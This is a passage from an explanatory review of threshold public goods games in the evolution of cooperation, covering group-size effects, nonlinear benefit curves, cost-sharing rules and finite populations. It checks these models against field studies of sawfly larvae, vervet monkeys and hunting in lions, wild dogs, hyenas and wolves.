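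De Jaegher also asks how often each kind of game should occur. If all thresholds and all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, groups of four face a volunteer's dilemma in 25 per cent of cases and a stag hunt in another 25 per cent. In 22 per cent there is both a tipping fraction and a stable mix, and in 28 per cent cooperation cannot persist. De Jaegher predicts that cooperation by a small or a large fraction of a group should be more common than cooperation by about half. Sentinels, where one guard may be enough, and group hunting seem to fit this prediction. But nothing suggests that thresholds and costs are evenly distributed in nature, and De Jaegher notes that nobody has systematically surveyed the cases.

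### What happens in larger groups

The same formula applies to larger groups when the threshold stays at three. In a group of ten, an individual has nine companions, and there are 36 ways to choose two of them. The gain from switching becomes 36x²(1 − x)^7 − 0.2, which is zero at x = 0.11 and x = 0.36. Both equilibria are lower than in groups of five. The same calculation gives the row for groups of 20.

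| Group size n, with k = 3 and c = 0.2 | Tipping fraction | Stable share of cooperators | Contributors per group at the stable mix | Groups that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 3.8 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 3.6 | 77% |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 3.5 | 70% |

Peña and Nöldeke (2018), in *Group size effects in social evolution*, prove that both equilibria fall as groups grow, as long as the mixed equilibria continue to exist and payoffs do not themselves depend on group size. This happens because a contribution decides the outcome when exactly two companions contribute, whatever the group size, and two is a smaller share of a larger group. In the table, the average number of contributors per group therefore changes little, from 3.8 to 3.5, while their share of the population falls by more than three quarters.

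In larger groups, therefore, fewer individuals cooperate at the stable mix, but cooperation can also start from a smaller share of cooperators. Peña and Nöldeke point out that evolutionary game theorists have paid less attention to the second effect. They suggest it might matter for bark beetles, which must attack a tree in large numbers to overcome its defences.

In a sequel, *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña (2020) show that the extra members of larger groups do not make up for the lower share of contributors. For any threshold above 1, both the chance of success and the average payoff at the stable mix fall as groups grow. This supports Mancur Olson's 1965 claim that larger groups do less to further their common interests. Even so, with k = 3 and a cost of 0.2, extremely large groups would have 3.3 contributors on average, and about 64 per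 cent of them would succeed.

At higher costs, cooperation disappears once groups become too large. With a threshold of three and a cost of 0.3, it can persist in groups of up to 11 but not in groups of 12. In an example from Peña and Nöldeke with a threshold of four and a cost of 0.36, it can persist in groups of five but not six.

These results hold when each member's benefit is the same in a large group as in a small one, as it roughly is for a warning or a shared defence. If members divide a fixed amount, as with meat, each gets less as the group grows. The stable fraction of contributors then falls further, and the tipping fraction may rise.

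### Sawfly larvae that defend themselves together

The predictions about group size are hard to test in animals because an experimenter has to change both the size of groups and the amount that their members contribute. In *Group Size Dependent Selection for Cooperation Versus Freeloading in Collective Chemical Defence*, Van Meyel, Ritter and colleagues (2026) changed both using larvae of a pine sawfly, *Neodiprion sertifer*, which look like caterpillars and feed in groups of five to more than a hundred. When a predator approaches, the larvae raise their heads and rear ends in a U-shape. Some then release a sticky, resinous fluid from their mouths, which makes it harder for ants to seize any of them. Earlier work found that larvae that repeatedly lose the fluid grow more slowly, and that some larvae never release it.

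In the first experiment, the researchers put larvae in groups of five or 20. In half of the groups of each size, they pressed the larvae with a cotton swab and removed the fluid the larvae released, leaving them with less to use later. There were ten groups of each size and treatment, making 40 groups and 500 larvae in all. The researchers placed one group of each kind near each of ten wood ant nests and counted the survivors after seven hours.

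As intended, treated larvae were less likely to release fluid when the researchers prodded a group, but just as likely to adopt the U-posture. Fewer of them survived the ants (p = 0.002), and the lack of defenders reduced survival more in groups of five than in groups of 20 (p = 0.0002 for the difference).

In the second experiment, the researchers measured how much the larvae contributed. They divided larvae from 16 families into groups of three, ten and 20, gave them unlimited food, and simulated an attack. Larvae were more likely to release fluid in groups of three than in larger groups, but the number releasing fluid per group did not differ significantly between group sizes (p = 0.15). Larvae were about equally likely to adopt the less demanding U-posture in groups of all three sizes, so larger groups had more larvae in that posture.

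This is close to the pattern in the table for k = 3, where larger groups have a lower share of contributors but a similar number of them. Van Meyel and colleagues also suggest a threshold explanation, in which defence may work as long as a critical number of larvae near the point of attack release fluid. A large group reaches that number with a smaller proportion of its members.

This is only a partial test of a threshold, because the researchers did not measure how survival depends on the number of defenders. They started from the simpler argument that each member of a larger group receives a smaller share of the benefit, which also predicts fewer contributions in larger groups, without any threshold. Dilution predicts the same, because an ant that takes one larva is less likely to take any particular larva when there are 20 of them. A constant number of contributors would point more specifically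 to a threshold, but with 13 to 27 groups of each size, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the numbers are equal.

The larvae also differ from the players in the model. *Direct and indirect benefits of cooperation in collective defense against predation* (2026), a related study of the same species, found that a larva that releases fluid protects itself as well as its companions. Larvae able to release fluid survived better regardless of how many others in their group could. The study also found that natural groups often consist of full siblings, whereas the model assumes a well-mixed population.

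Another difference is that the model describes fixed strategies whose shares change over generations, whereas these larvae changed their behaviour within days. Siblings contributed more or less depending on the group the researchers had put them in. The theory can partly accommodate this, since Peña and colleagues note that x can also stand for each individual's probability of contributing. Selection would then have to have shaped how larvae respond to group size. Daly, Higginson and colleagues (2012), in *Density-dependent investment in costly anti-predator defences*, also found a response to group size in caterpillars of the butterfly *Pieris brassicae*, which regurgitated less readily, and in smaller amounts, in groups than alone.

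The second experiment found no sign of the cost. Larvae that released fluid in the test did not differ from the others in growth, pupal weight or number of eggs. Plentiful food may have hidden the cost, but without an estimate of c, nobody can calculate what share of larvae should contribute.

### Vervet monkeys and the cost of assembling

In the games so far, larger groups do worse because their members contribute less often. A study of vervet monkeys offers another explanation, that members of large groups are too far apart to act together. Gareta García, van de Waal and colleagues (2026), in *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size*, examined fights between neighbouring groups, which often compete for food such as a fruiting tree. Larger groups won more often in 25 of the 33 studies they reviewed, which covered various species. Seven found no effect,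 and in the remaining one, on vervet monkeys, smaller groups won more often.

To find out why, they used more than 5,000 observations of three wild groups in South Africa, averaging about 21, 34 and 51 members. Larger groups were more spread out. The smallest was most often spread over 20 to 50 metres and the largest over more than 100 metres. They then analysed 71 contests among four groups, sorting each group's spread into four distance classes. A group's odds of winning fell by about 40 per cent (plausible range 11 to 61 per cent) for each class by which it was more spread out than its rival.

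Their mathematical model links this to food. A group that fits into one tree can stay together, but a larger group must spread over several, so its members have to travel to reach a fight. Each animal's willingness to fight rises with its share of the food at stake and falls with the average effort needed to assemble. In one setting, where a tree feeds ten animals, a group of nine sends about five fighters, a group of 15 three or four, a group of 20 fewer than two, and a group of 25 none.

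Gareta García and colleagues conclude that theories of cooperation in groups may have overemphasised cheating and overlooked the difficulty of coordinating. The criticism is fair for the linear game, where free riding is the only problem, but less fair for threshold games, where cooperation can fail without any free riding. When everyone must contribute, nobody can free ride successfully, yet cooperation still collapses if too few individuals cooperate at the start. Even at the stable mix with k = 3 and five members, 9 per cent of groups fail because random grouping gives them too few cooperators, while 65 per cent have more than they need.

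Threshold games leave out distance. The cost c is the same in a group of five as in a group of 50, although reaching the others may take much longer in the larger one. In the example, going from five members to ten at a cost of 0.2 lowers the success rate from 91 to 77 per cent. If the larger group also has to travel farther, so that the cost rises to 0.3, the stable share of cooperators falls to 0.25, the tipping fraction rises to 0.20, and only 48 per cent of groups succeed. At a cost of 0.31, cooperation can no longer persist.

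The monkey data cannot show whether cheating or distance matters more. The model of fighting cannot compare the two because it contains no free riding in the sense of the threshold game: an animal's decision does not depend on whether its own participation would change the result. The field data come from only four groups, which the researchers acknowledge is a small sample, and the analysis relates victory to spread without counting how many monkeys fought.

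Data on which monkeys fight and which eat afterwards would help to separate free riders from loners. A monkey that stays away from a fight and then feeds in the captured tree is a free rider. One that was too far away to join and also misses the food has gained nothing from the others' effort, and Gareta García and colleagues suggest calling it a loner.

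## Benefits that rise gradually, shared costs and small populations

Besides leaving out distance, a threshold game leaves out benefits that rise gradually. Its benefit arrives all at once, but a fourth lioness may improve a hunt that three can manage, and half the usual amount of an enzyme may still release some food.

Archetti and Scheuring give chemical reasons to expect the benefits of secreted goods to rise gradually. The effect of an enzyme usually levels off as its concentration rises. If the enzyme has several active sites that influence one another, the effect can first accelerate and then level off, which gives an S-shaped curve. Chains of enzymes that activate one another can make this curve so steep that it resembles a switch. In *Stable Heterogeneity for the Production of Diffusible Factors in Cell Populations*, Archetti (2014) concludes that neither linear benefits nor steadily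 diminishing returns are good approximations for such molecules.

### Counting sign changes

For any benefit curve, a player who switches to contributing gains the benefit that one more contributor adds, minus the cost. The equilibria are the contributor frequencies at which this gain, averaged over random groups, is zero. With more than five players, the equation for these frequencies generally has no exact solution formula.

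Peña and colleagues count sign changes in the list of gains instead of solving the equation. This works for any benefit curve because averaging smooths the list. When the share of cooperators x is 0, all the weight is on the first gain, and when x is 1, all of it is on the last. In between, the weight moves gradually along the list. The average gain therefore starts and ends with the same signs as the list and cannot change sign more often, so smoothing can only remove sign changes in pairs.

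If the gain from contributing changes sign only once as more of the other group members contribute, a change from positive to negative gives a stable mix of contributors and non-contributors, and a change from negative to positive gives a tipping fraction. If the gain is negative, then positive, then negative again, both exist as long as the average gain is above zero at some fraction of contributors, as in the games with intermediate thresholds.

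The table applies this to groups of five. Under every curve each member gets 1 if all five contribute, and contributing costs 0.25.

| Benefit curve | Added by each successive contributor | Gain from switching, with 0 to 4 other contributors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | −0.05, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05 | Cooperators die out |
| Accelerating | 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.28, 0.44 | −0.21, −0.17, −0.09, 0.03, 0.19 | Tipping fraction 0.66, full cooperation above it |
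| Levelling off | 0.44, 0.28, 0.16, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.19, 0.03, −0.09, −0.17, −0.21 | Stable mix at 0.34, no tipping fraction |
| S-shaped | 0.05, 0.20, 0.50, 0.20, 0.05 | −0.20, −0.05, 0.25, −0.05, −0.20 | Tipping fraction 0.32, stable mix at 0.68 |
| Step at three | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.25, −0.25, 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 | Tipping fraction 0.29, stable mix at 0.71 |

An accelerating benefit leads to the same kind of outcome as a task that needs everyone, and a benefit that levels off leads to the same kind as a task that needs one volunteer. Motro proved in 1991 that curves of these two kinds allow at most one mixed equilibrium. Bach and colleagues proved that, for some S-shaped curves, there is a highest cost at which cooperation can persist. Peña and colleagues extend the proof to all S-shaped curves.

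### Synergy and discounting

Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, describe accelerating and levelling-off benefits with a single number. Each further contributor adds a times as much as the one before. Contributions reinforce one another (synergy) if a is above 1, and lose value (discounting) if it is below 1. When a is exactly 1, the game is the linear public goods game. With a cost of 1, the average gain from switching is

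(F/n) (1 − x + ax)^(n − 1) − 1

In the linear game with five players and a factor F of 3, cooperators die out. If each contribution is worth 1.5 times the previous one, cooperation spreads once more than 27 per cent of the population cooperates. With a factor of 8, everyone cooperates in the linear game, but the population settles at 55 per cent cooperators if each contribution is worth only 0.8 times the previous one.

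Hauert and colleagues also let the benefit grow at different rates for cooperators and defectors, and thought that this could produce up to n − 1 mixed equilibria. Peña and colleagues showed, by counting sign changes, that there are never more than two, however large the group.

Hauert and McAvoy use a different rule, in which the multiplication factor rises or falls by a constant amount with each additional contributor. If the factor is 3 for a lone contributor and 6 when all five contribute, the tipping fraction is one third. This rule produces the same kinds of outcome as the constant-ratio rule. Llabrés and colleagues extend the analysis of nonlinear benefits to populations in which individuals interact both in pairs and in threes.

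In nature, the same group may face synergy at one time and discounting at another. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) model this in *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments*, where each group plays the discounting game with probability p and the synergistic game otherwise. Suppose there are five players, the multiplication factor F is 6, p is 0.8, and each contribution is worth half the previous one under discounting and 1.5 times the previous one under synergy. A player's expected net gain from contributing, when zero to four others contribute, is then 0.20, −0.16, −0.22, −0.07 and 0.28, in units of the cost of contributing. The gains are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, the reverse of the S-shaped case. Cooperators spread when rare and settle at 18 per cent of the population, but a population that starts above 74 per cent goes on to full cooperation.

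Jiang and colleagues then let p rise as cooperators become more common, which can produce endless cycles. Cooperators spread while synergy is likely, but their spread makes discounting more likely, and they decline until synergy becomes likely again. In the model, a central authority adjusts p. Bacteria have no such authority, so their cycles would need a physical cause, such as nutrients that run out as producers multiply.

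### When a step is a fair approximation

Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Coexistence of cooperation and defection in public goods games*, treat the linear game and the step as opposite extremes of one family of benefit curves. Between them lie S-shaped curves in which the benefit is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−s(j − m)))

Here j is the number of contributors, m is the midpoint of the curve and s is its steepness. With s = 1.5, a group one contributor short of the midpoint gets 18 per cent of the maximum and a group one contributor past it gets 82 per cent. With s = 5, the figures are below 1 and above 99 per cent. Archetti and Scheuring conclude that a step function approximates nonlinear public goods well, because cooperators and defectors can also coexist in the intermediate cases.

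The numbers in the table support this for a fairly steep curve. Replacing the S-shape with a step lowers the tipping fraction only from 32 to 29 per cent and raises the stable mix only from 68 to 71 per cent. The highest cost at which cooperation persists changes more, from 0.29 to 0.375. At a cost of 0.33, the step would therefore predict a stable mix where the S-shaped benefit allows no cooperation.

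The step approximation fails sooner when the benefit curve is gentler. Suppose that successive contributors add 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 to the benefit, and that contributing costs 0.25. Only the third contributor gains by contributing, so the net gain changes sign twice. But the average net gain is negative at every share of cooperators, so cooperation dies out. A step at three contributors would instead predict a stable mix with 71 per cent cooperators.

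The two models also differ when the cost of contributing is low. With a step, a lone contributor achieves nothing, so a population of defectors is stable however low the cost. With the S-shaped curve, a lone contributor adds 0.05. At a cost of 0.04, contributing to the S-shaped benefit always gives a net gain and cooperators spread from any starting share, while the step at three still has a tipping fraction of 9 per cent. Whether cooperation can start from a single mutant therefore depends on how much one individual achieves alone.

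These models also restrict individuals to contributing fully or not at all, but a cell can secrete more enzyme or less. *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025) lets contributions vary continuously in a population where individuals interact with their neighbours. With an S-shaped benefit, selection stops changing the average contribution at two levels at most. Selection moves the population towards the stable level, where the group's total is above the midpoint of the curve, and away from the tipping point, where the total is below it. Both are amounts of effort, instead of shares of cooperators as in the all-or-nothing models.

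Behaviour can create a threshold even when the benefit is linear. Suppose the same five individuals play the linear game repeatedly. Reciprocators contribute in the first round, and later only if at least three players contributed in the round before. With a cost of 1, a factor of 3 and four further rounds on average, the gains from being a reciprocator instead of a defector are −0.4, −0.4, 2.8, −2.0 and −2.0 when zero to four of the other players are reciprocators. The third reciprocator keeps the cooperation going, while a fourth contributes in five rounds in which the other three would have contributed anyway. Peña and colleagues point out that this is a threshold game in which the cost depends on the number of contributors. Here the tipping fraction is 18 per cent and the stable share is 59 per cent.

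### A minimum number, then a rising return

Pacheco and colleagues combine the threshold game with the linear game. If fewer than k individuals contribute, nobody gets anything. With k or more, the group's benefit is proportional to the total contributions. This fits their reading of the Etosha hunts, in which three lionesses can succeed and four do better.

In groups of three that need two contributors, with a cost of 1 and a factor F of 2.5, each contribution is worth 0.83 to every member if the group reaches the minimum.

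| Contributors among the other two | Gain from switching, linear game | Gain from switching, minimum of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.17 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

Cooperation always dies out in the linear game with these numbers. The minimum makes a lone contributor worse off, but it also makes the second contributor's choice matter much more, because that contributor secures the return on both contributions. Averaging the gains gives

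(F/3) (4x − 3x²) − 1

The expression 4x − 3x² is largest at x = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The gain can therefore be positive only if F is above 2.25, which agrees with the general formula in the supplement by Pacheco and colleagues. With F = 2.5, the equilibria are at 0.46 and 0.88. A population that starts above 46 per cent cooperators settles at 88 per cent, where about 96 per cent of groups reach the minimum. The average payoff there is 1.28, compared with 1.5 if everyone cooperated.

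If F rises above 3, the third contributor gets back more than it puts in. Full cooperation is then stable, and the only mixed equilibrium is a tipping point, at 27 per cent contributors when F is 3.5. In a pure threshold game that needs two contributors out of three, full cooperation is never stable, because the third contributor adds nothing to the benefit. Two hunts that need the same minimum number of hunters can therefore differ in whether free riders persist, depending on how much an extra hunter adds.

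### Who pays, and when

So far each contributor's cost has been the same whatever the others did. In a snowdrift game, drivers stuck behind a bank of snow divide the shovelling, so each does less when more of them help. *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games* (Souza, Pacheco and Santos, 2009) adds a threshold to this game. If at least k individuals contribute, they split the total cost of the job equally. If fewer do, the job fails, and each contributor still bears 1/k of that cost. Souza and colleagues give the examples of an Amish community building a church and neighbours stacking sandbags against a flood.

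The economists Höffler (1999) and Herold (2012) studied games in which contributors bear a cost only if the group reaches the threshold, which has the same effect as a full refund after a failure. Herold also considered the opposite rule, in which contributors bear a cost only if the group fails. The table compares these rules for groups of five that need three contributors, with a benefit of 1.

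| Cost rule | Gain from switching, with 0 to 4 other contributors | Tipping fraction | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributor pays 0.2 | −0.20, −0.20, 0.80, −0.20, −0.20 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Contributors split a total of 0.6 | −0.20, −0.20, 0.80, −0.15, −0.12 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Contributors pay 0.2 only after success | 0, 0, 0.80, −0.20, −0.20 | none | 0.77 |
| Contributors pay 0.2 only after failure | −0.20, −0.20, 1.00, 0, 0 | 0.21 | 1 |

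Splitting the cost changes little here, and Peña and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. When the threshold lies between 1 and n, any positive cost, however it varies with the number of contributors, leads either to a tipping fraction with a stable mix or to the loss of cooperation. Splitting the cost matters more when costs are higher. Cooperation can then persist until the total cost is 1.24 times the benefit to each member, which is 0.41 times that benefit for each of three contributors. With a fixed individual cost, the limit is 0.375 times the benefit. The total cost can exceed the benefit to one member because the contributors share it.

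Splitting the cost matters more when one contributor is enough. In groups of five with a cost of 0.2, the stable share of contributors rises from 33 per cent with a fixed cost to 46 per cent with a shared one. *Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions* (2008) finds that this share falls roughly in proportion to 1/n in large groups, so the average number of contributors per group hardly changes. At a cost of 0.2, that number approaches 2.7 with a shared cost and 1.6 with a fixed one.

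If cooperators lose nothing unless their group succeeds, the tipping fraction disappears, but cooperation still does not start easily. When 1 per cent of the population cooperate, a cooperator's average advantage is only about 0.0005, because it almost never meets two others. In a population of ordinary size, chance would affect such a rare type's survival more than selection would.

A fixed cost best describes enzyme secretion, unless cells reduce their output when enough enzyme is present. A shared cost suits hunts in which the main cost is danger from the prey, if each additional attacker draws some of that danger away from the others. It does not suit the energy spent on a long chase, because each hunter has to run the distance herself.

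A model in which contributors bear the cost only if the group succeeds would suit hunters that take risks only once enough others are in position. It also comes close to describing cells that start to secrete only at high density, apart from the cost of the signal. A model in which contributors bear the cost only if the group fails could describe a hunt in which participants eat first and the extra meat makes up for their effort.

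### When the population is little larger than the group

The replicator equation assumes an infinite population. Pacheco and colleagues also examine well-mixed populations of fixed size Z. One randomly chosen individual at a time compares its payoff with another's, and the higher the other's payoff, the more likely the individual is to copy the other's strategy. Groups have ten members and need five contributors, and Z ranges from 10 to 500.

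With F = 12, an infinite population reaches full cooperation if it starts above the tipping fraction of 28 per cent. In a population of 10, cooperators do worse than defectors whatever the mix. In a population of 20, they do better only when between 8 and 11 individuals cooperate, so unlike in an infinite population, they also do worse when they are too common. As the population grows to 100 and then 500, the results approach those for an infinite population.

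Pacheco and colleagues report that in populations of 40 or more, cooperators are no longer at a disadvantage when they are common. This is inconsistent with their own formula. When nearly everyone cooperates, every group passes the threshold, so the game is effectively linear. In a linear game with these numbers, defectors do better until the population reaches 55.

With F = 8, an infinite population has a tipping point at 35 per cent cooperators and a stable mix at 71 per cent. In populations of 10 and 20, cooperators do worse than defectors whatever their share. In a population of 40, they do better when half the individuals cooperate, so the two equilibria appear at a population size between 20 and 40.

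Part of the reason is that an individual cannot be its own companion. In a population of 20 with 10 cooperators, a cooperator has 9 other cooperators among its 19 possible companions, while a defector has 10, so defectors meet cooperators slightly more often. The difference is negligible in a population of thousands, but in groups of ten drawn from these 20 individuals, a defector has on average almost half a cooperating companion more than a cooperator does.

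The extreme case is a population that forms a single group. If all ten members cooperate and F is 12, each gets a payoff of 11. If one of them stops contributing, its payoff falls to 10.8, but the others' payoffs fall to 9.8. The defector has harmed itself, but it does better than everyone it competes with, so defection spreads. Biologists call behaviour that harms the actor and harms others more "spite", and W. D. Hamilton described this effect of small populations in 1970. Hauert and McAvoy show that the same happens for any benefit curve when the group includes the whole population, because there are no differences between groups to offset the cooperators' disadvantage within their group.

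Souza and colleagues found the same pattern with shared costs. In a population of 50 with a threshold of five cooperators, the range of proportions of cooperators at which they do better than defectors shrinks as groups grow from 10 members to 40, and it disappears in large enough groups.

In these models, a lion population is the set of animals whose offspring compete for the same places, which may be larger than a pride. If lionesses competed only with members of their own pride, and most of the pride joined each hunt, the models would predict much less cooperation than the replicator equation does. If they compete with lionesses from many prides, the difference is small.

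Finite populations also differ in the long run. Without mutation, chance eventually removes one of the two types, even if selection favours a mix. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, add rare mutations and ask how common cooperators are on average over a very long time, when selection is weak. They allow the multiplication factor to depend in any way on the number of contributors. Only its value when the whole group cooperates turns out to matter. Cooperators are the more common type on average if this value is greater than

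n(Z − 1) / (Z − n)

The rest of the curve has no effect because a weakly selected population drifts through every possible mix. Each successive contributor's addition to the benefit counts equally in the average over all mixes, and these additions sum to the benefit of full cooperation. The five curves in the first table have the same total, so each gives an average gain of −0.05. In a population of 100 with a selection strength of 0.01, cooperators would make up 48.6 per cent in the long run with any of these curves, compared with 50 per cent without selection.

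The replicator equation, by contrast, predicts no cooperators for the linear curve and a stable mix with 71 per cent cooperators for the step. Hauert and McAvoy explain that which result applies depends on the strength of selection multiplied by the size of the population. When this product is large, a population can stay near a stable mix for an extremely long time, and the shape of the benefit curve strongly affects the outcome. The product can be large in a well-mixed culture of a billion bacteria even if the game has little effect on growth, but a population of a few dozen lions would need a game with large effects on survival or reproduction.

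## How the number of hunters affects the success of a hunt

The simplest benefit curve for a hunt plots the chance of a kill against the number of hunters. In lions, wolves, spotted hyenas and African wild dogs, biologists have mostly found that this chance rises from the first few hunters onwards and then levels off. If these hunts had a threshold in the models' sense, the chance would instead stay close to zero until the k-th hunter joined and then jump.

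### What extra hunters contribute

On the open plains of Etosha, an extra lioness helps mainly by catching prey that another lioness chases. Stander found that 73 per cent of captures in coordinated hunts of large or fast prey were ambushes, usually with a rush of less than 10 metres. In the rest, a lioness chased the animal for 20 to 150 metres.

Two lionesses are enough for an ambush. Stander watched one pair hunt together without companions 145 times. They tended to keep the prey between them in a straight line, so that an animal fleeing from one ran towards the other. The few times the lioness who usually took the left side went right, her partner moved to the left of centre.

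Positions also mattered in larger groups. In the pride that Stander observed most, 17 per cent of hunts succeeded when more than half of the lionesses took their usual positions, compared with 7 per cent when fewer than half did. This fits Boza and Számadó's argument that an encircling hunt depends on how many positions are occupied, but it also means that success depends on more than the number of hunters.

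Once an Etosha lioness had caught an animal, she usually killed it alone, even if it was an adult zebra. A second lioness helped in only four of 156 kills. Larger prey is harder to hold. Creel, Goodheart and colleagues (2026), in *Prey depletion and the effect of group size on cooperative hunting*, describe a male lion pinning an adult buffalo with his weight while a lioness suffocated it. MacNulty, Tallian and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Group Size on the Success of Wolves Hunting Bison*, note that bison often escaped after wolves had bitten and restrained them.

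A group can also kill more than one animal in a single hunt. Creel and colleagues photographed wild dogs pulling down a puku, a medium-sized antelope, while three pack members turned to chase another from the same herd. When large carnivores make a multiple kill, they usually take several young animals, or a mother and her young. Researchers who record only whether a hunt succeeded miss this benefit, which may keep growing with group size after the success rate levels off.

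### Lions in Etosha and the Serengeti

Coordinated groups of lionesses in Etosha succeeded in 27 per cent of their hunts, while solitary lionesses caught large or fast prey only 2.3 per cent of the time.

Stander's 2.3 per cent success rate for lions hunting alone in Etosha is less reliable than it looks. It requires at least 43 solitary hunts, one of them successful. But Stander also writes that only 1 per cent of hunts were solitary, and a companion paper, *Foraging dynamics of lions in a semi-arid environment* (1992), is based on 920 capture attempts, 1 per cent of which is about nine. The two percentages cannot both refer to those 920 attempts. Solitary hunting clearly worked badly in Etosha, but the exact rate is probably based on very few kills.

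In *Hunting success of lions in a semi-arid environment* (1993), Stander and Albon found that success with the five main prey species rose linearly with the number of lionesses, over a range that Creel and colleagues give as one to seven. Taken literally, a linear rise means there is no minimum number of hunters and no plateau, as in the linear public goods game. However, Stander and Albon used generalized linear models, which usually fit a straight line to the logarithm of the odds when outcomes are either success or failure. If theirs did, the curve accelerated while success was low, with each lioness adding more than the one before.

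Neither version matches the threshold of three lionesses, below which a hunt is impossible, that Pacheco and colleagues read into Stander's account. Pairs hunted regularly in Etosha. In the dry season they were the most common group, and lionesses in pairs got more food per day than those in groups of any other size. A hunt with two wings and a centre may need at least three lionesses, but they had other ways to catch a springbok.

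The advantage of pairs also shows that the success rate is only part of the benefit, because larger groups caught prey more often but had to divide it among more animals. According to *Why lions form groups* (1990), when prey was scarce, Serengeti lionesses foraged most successfully alone or in groups of five or six. When prey was abundant, group size made no significant difference.

Cooperation in hunting also seems to matter less in the Serengeti than in Etosha. George Schaller (1972), quoted by Creel and colleagues, recorded 37 kills in 249 solitary hunts (15 per cent) and 82 kills in 273 group hunts (30 per cent). In *Fission-Fusion Group Dynamics and Cooperative Hunting Stabilise Social Carnivore Populations*, Fryxell, Mduma and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that Serengeti lions cooperate when hunting prey other than Cape buffalo. Large prides split into small hunting parties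 and come together again, and a model based on this splitting predicts that large prides can persist.

According to Hughes (2026), in *The Secret Lives of Serengeti Lions*, Fryxell and colleagues combined 12 years of data on the hunting group sizes of radio-collared females with a model of lions hunting wildebeest. They therefore inferred the lack of cooperation partly from how lions group and how well a model fits, which is less direct than watching hunts, as Stander did. Both findings can be right, because solitary lions in East Africa, where prey is denser, succeed in 11 to 29 per cent of their hunts, which leaves less room for companions to improve their success.

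### Extra chances or cooperation

Hunting success can rise with group size even if the hunters don't cooperate, because when each animal chases its own prey, a larger group has more chances of a kill. Hubel, Myatt and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Additive opportunistic capture explains group hunting benefits in African wild dogs* by fitting collars with GPS and motion sensors to all six adults of one pack in wooded savannah in Botswana. The collars recorded 1,119 chases. The researchers assumed that a chase had ended in a kill if the rest of the pack gathered at the spot where it ended for at least five minutes.

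A dog made a kill in 15.5 per cent of its chases, and this rate did not rise when others were running too. The group's kill rate rose as more dogs took part, but it was no higher than the individual rate multiplied by the number of dogs. The dogs travelled together and shared the meat, but in 40 per cent of the chases with three or more dogs, most or all of them ran in different directions. When they ran the same way, the researchers saw no clear division of roles.

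Suppose that each dog independently has a 15.5 per cent chance of making a kill. Two dogs both fail with probability 0.845 × 0.845, or 0.714, so at least one succeeds 29 per cent of the time. The chance rises to 49 per cent with four dogs and 64 per cent with six. The second dog adds 13 percentage points and the sixth adds 7. The chance of success therefore levels off gradually as independent hunters are added, even though there is no minimum number and no dog holds back. If every kill counts, instead of only the first, the benefit rises in a straight line.

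The same calculation gives a rough test of cooperation in other species by finding how many independent hunters, each as successful as a solitary animal, would match a real group's success rate. The hyena figures come from Hans Kruuk's 1972 study of hyenas hunting wildebeest calves. Creel and colleagues give the location as Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater, while Hayward (2006), in *Prey preferences of the spotted hyaena (Crocuta crocuta)*, gives it as the Serengeti.

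| Hunters | Success alone | Success in a group | Independent hunters needed to match the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lions, Etosha, coordinated hunts | 2.3% | 27% | 13.5 |
| Lions, Serengeti | 15% | 30% | 2.2 |
| Hyenas, Ngorongoro Crater | 15% | 74% | 8.3 |
| Hyenas, Serengeti, pairs | 15% | 23% | 1.6 |
| Hyenas, Serengeti, three or more | 15% | 31% | 2.3 |

Etosha lionesses, which hunted in groups of 3.6 on average, did far better than the same number of independent hunters would have. Even if the true solitary success rate were 5 per cent, it would take six independent lionesses to match them. Pairs of Serengeti hyenas did slightly worse than two independent hunters. The two accounts of Kruuk's data describe hyenas hunting the same kind of prey very differently. Location may explain part of the difference, but one account also combines all groups. Anyone who fits a benefit curve to "Kruuk's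 hyenas" has to say which figures they used.

In spotted hyenas, the effect of group size on hunting success also depends on the prey. Holekamp, Smale and colleagues recorded 272 hunting attempts over seven years in Kenya's Masai Mara (*Hunting rates and hunting success in the spotted hyena (Crocuta crocuta)*, 1997). Lone hyenas made more than 75 per cent of the attempts, even against antelope three times their weight. About a third of all attempts succeeded, and success rose with group size up to three and then levelled off. Zebra was the only common prey that hyenas usually hunted in groups.

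In the Kalahari, Gus Mills found that hyenas hunting wildebeest and gemsbok, a large antelope, were equally successful in groups of all sizes. When group size has no effect, one hunter is enough, and the hunt is a volunteer's dilemma if the lone hunter's chance of a kill is worth the effort. In Harris's hawks, James Bednarz found that success against rabbits and hares rose with each increase in group size from one to six, and only groups killed mammals larger than the hawks. Creel and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that hunting in groups usually, but not always, raises success.

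### Wolves hunting elk and bison

The most detailed measurements of the curve come from wolves in Yellowstone National Park, where the same researchers used the same methods for two kinds of prey. In *Nonlinear effects of group size on the success of wolves hunting elk*, MacNulty, Smith and colleagues (2012) analysed 469 encounters between wolves and elk from 1995 to 2003, mostly involving five packs. They divided a hunt into attacking a herd, singling out one animal, and biting and holding it, which for elk nearly always leads to a kill. At each stage, they counted only the wolves that took part, so a pack of ten might count as a hunting group of three.

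They then compared statistical models of how success changes with group size. One model had no effect of group size, and another had a steady effect. The others had one steady effect up to a breakpoint and a different one beyond it, with a separate model for each breakpoint from two to nine wolves. They scored the models with the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure of fit with a penalty for complexity. Models within two points of the best score remain plausible.

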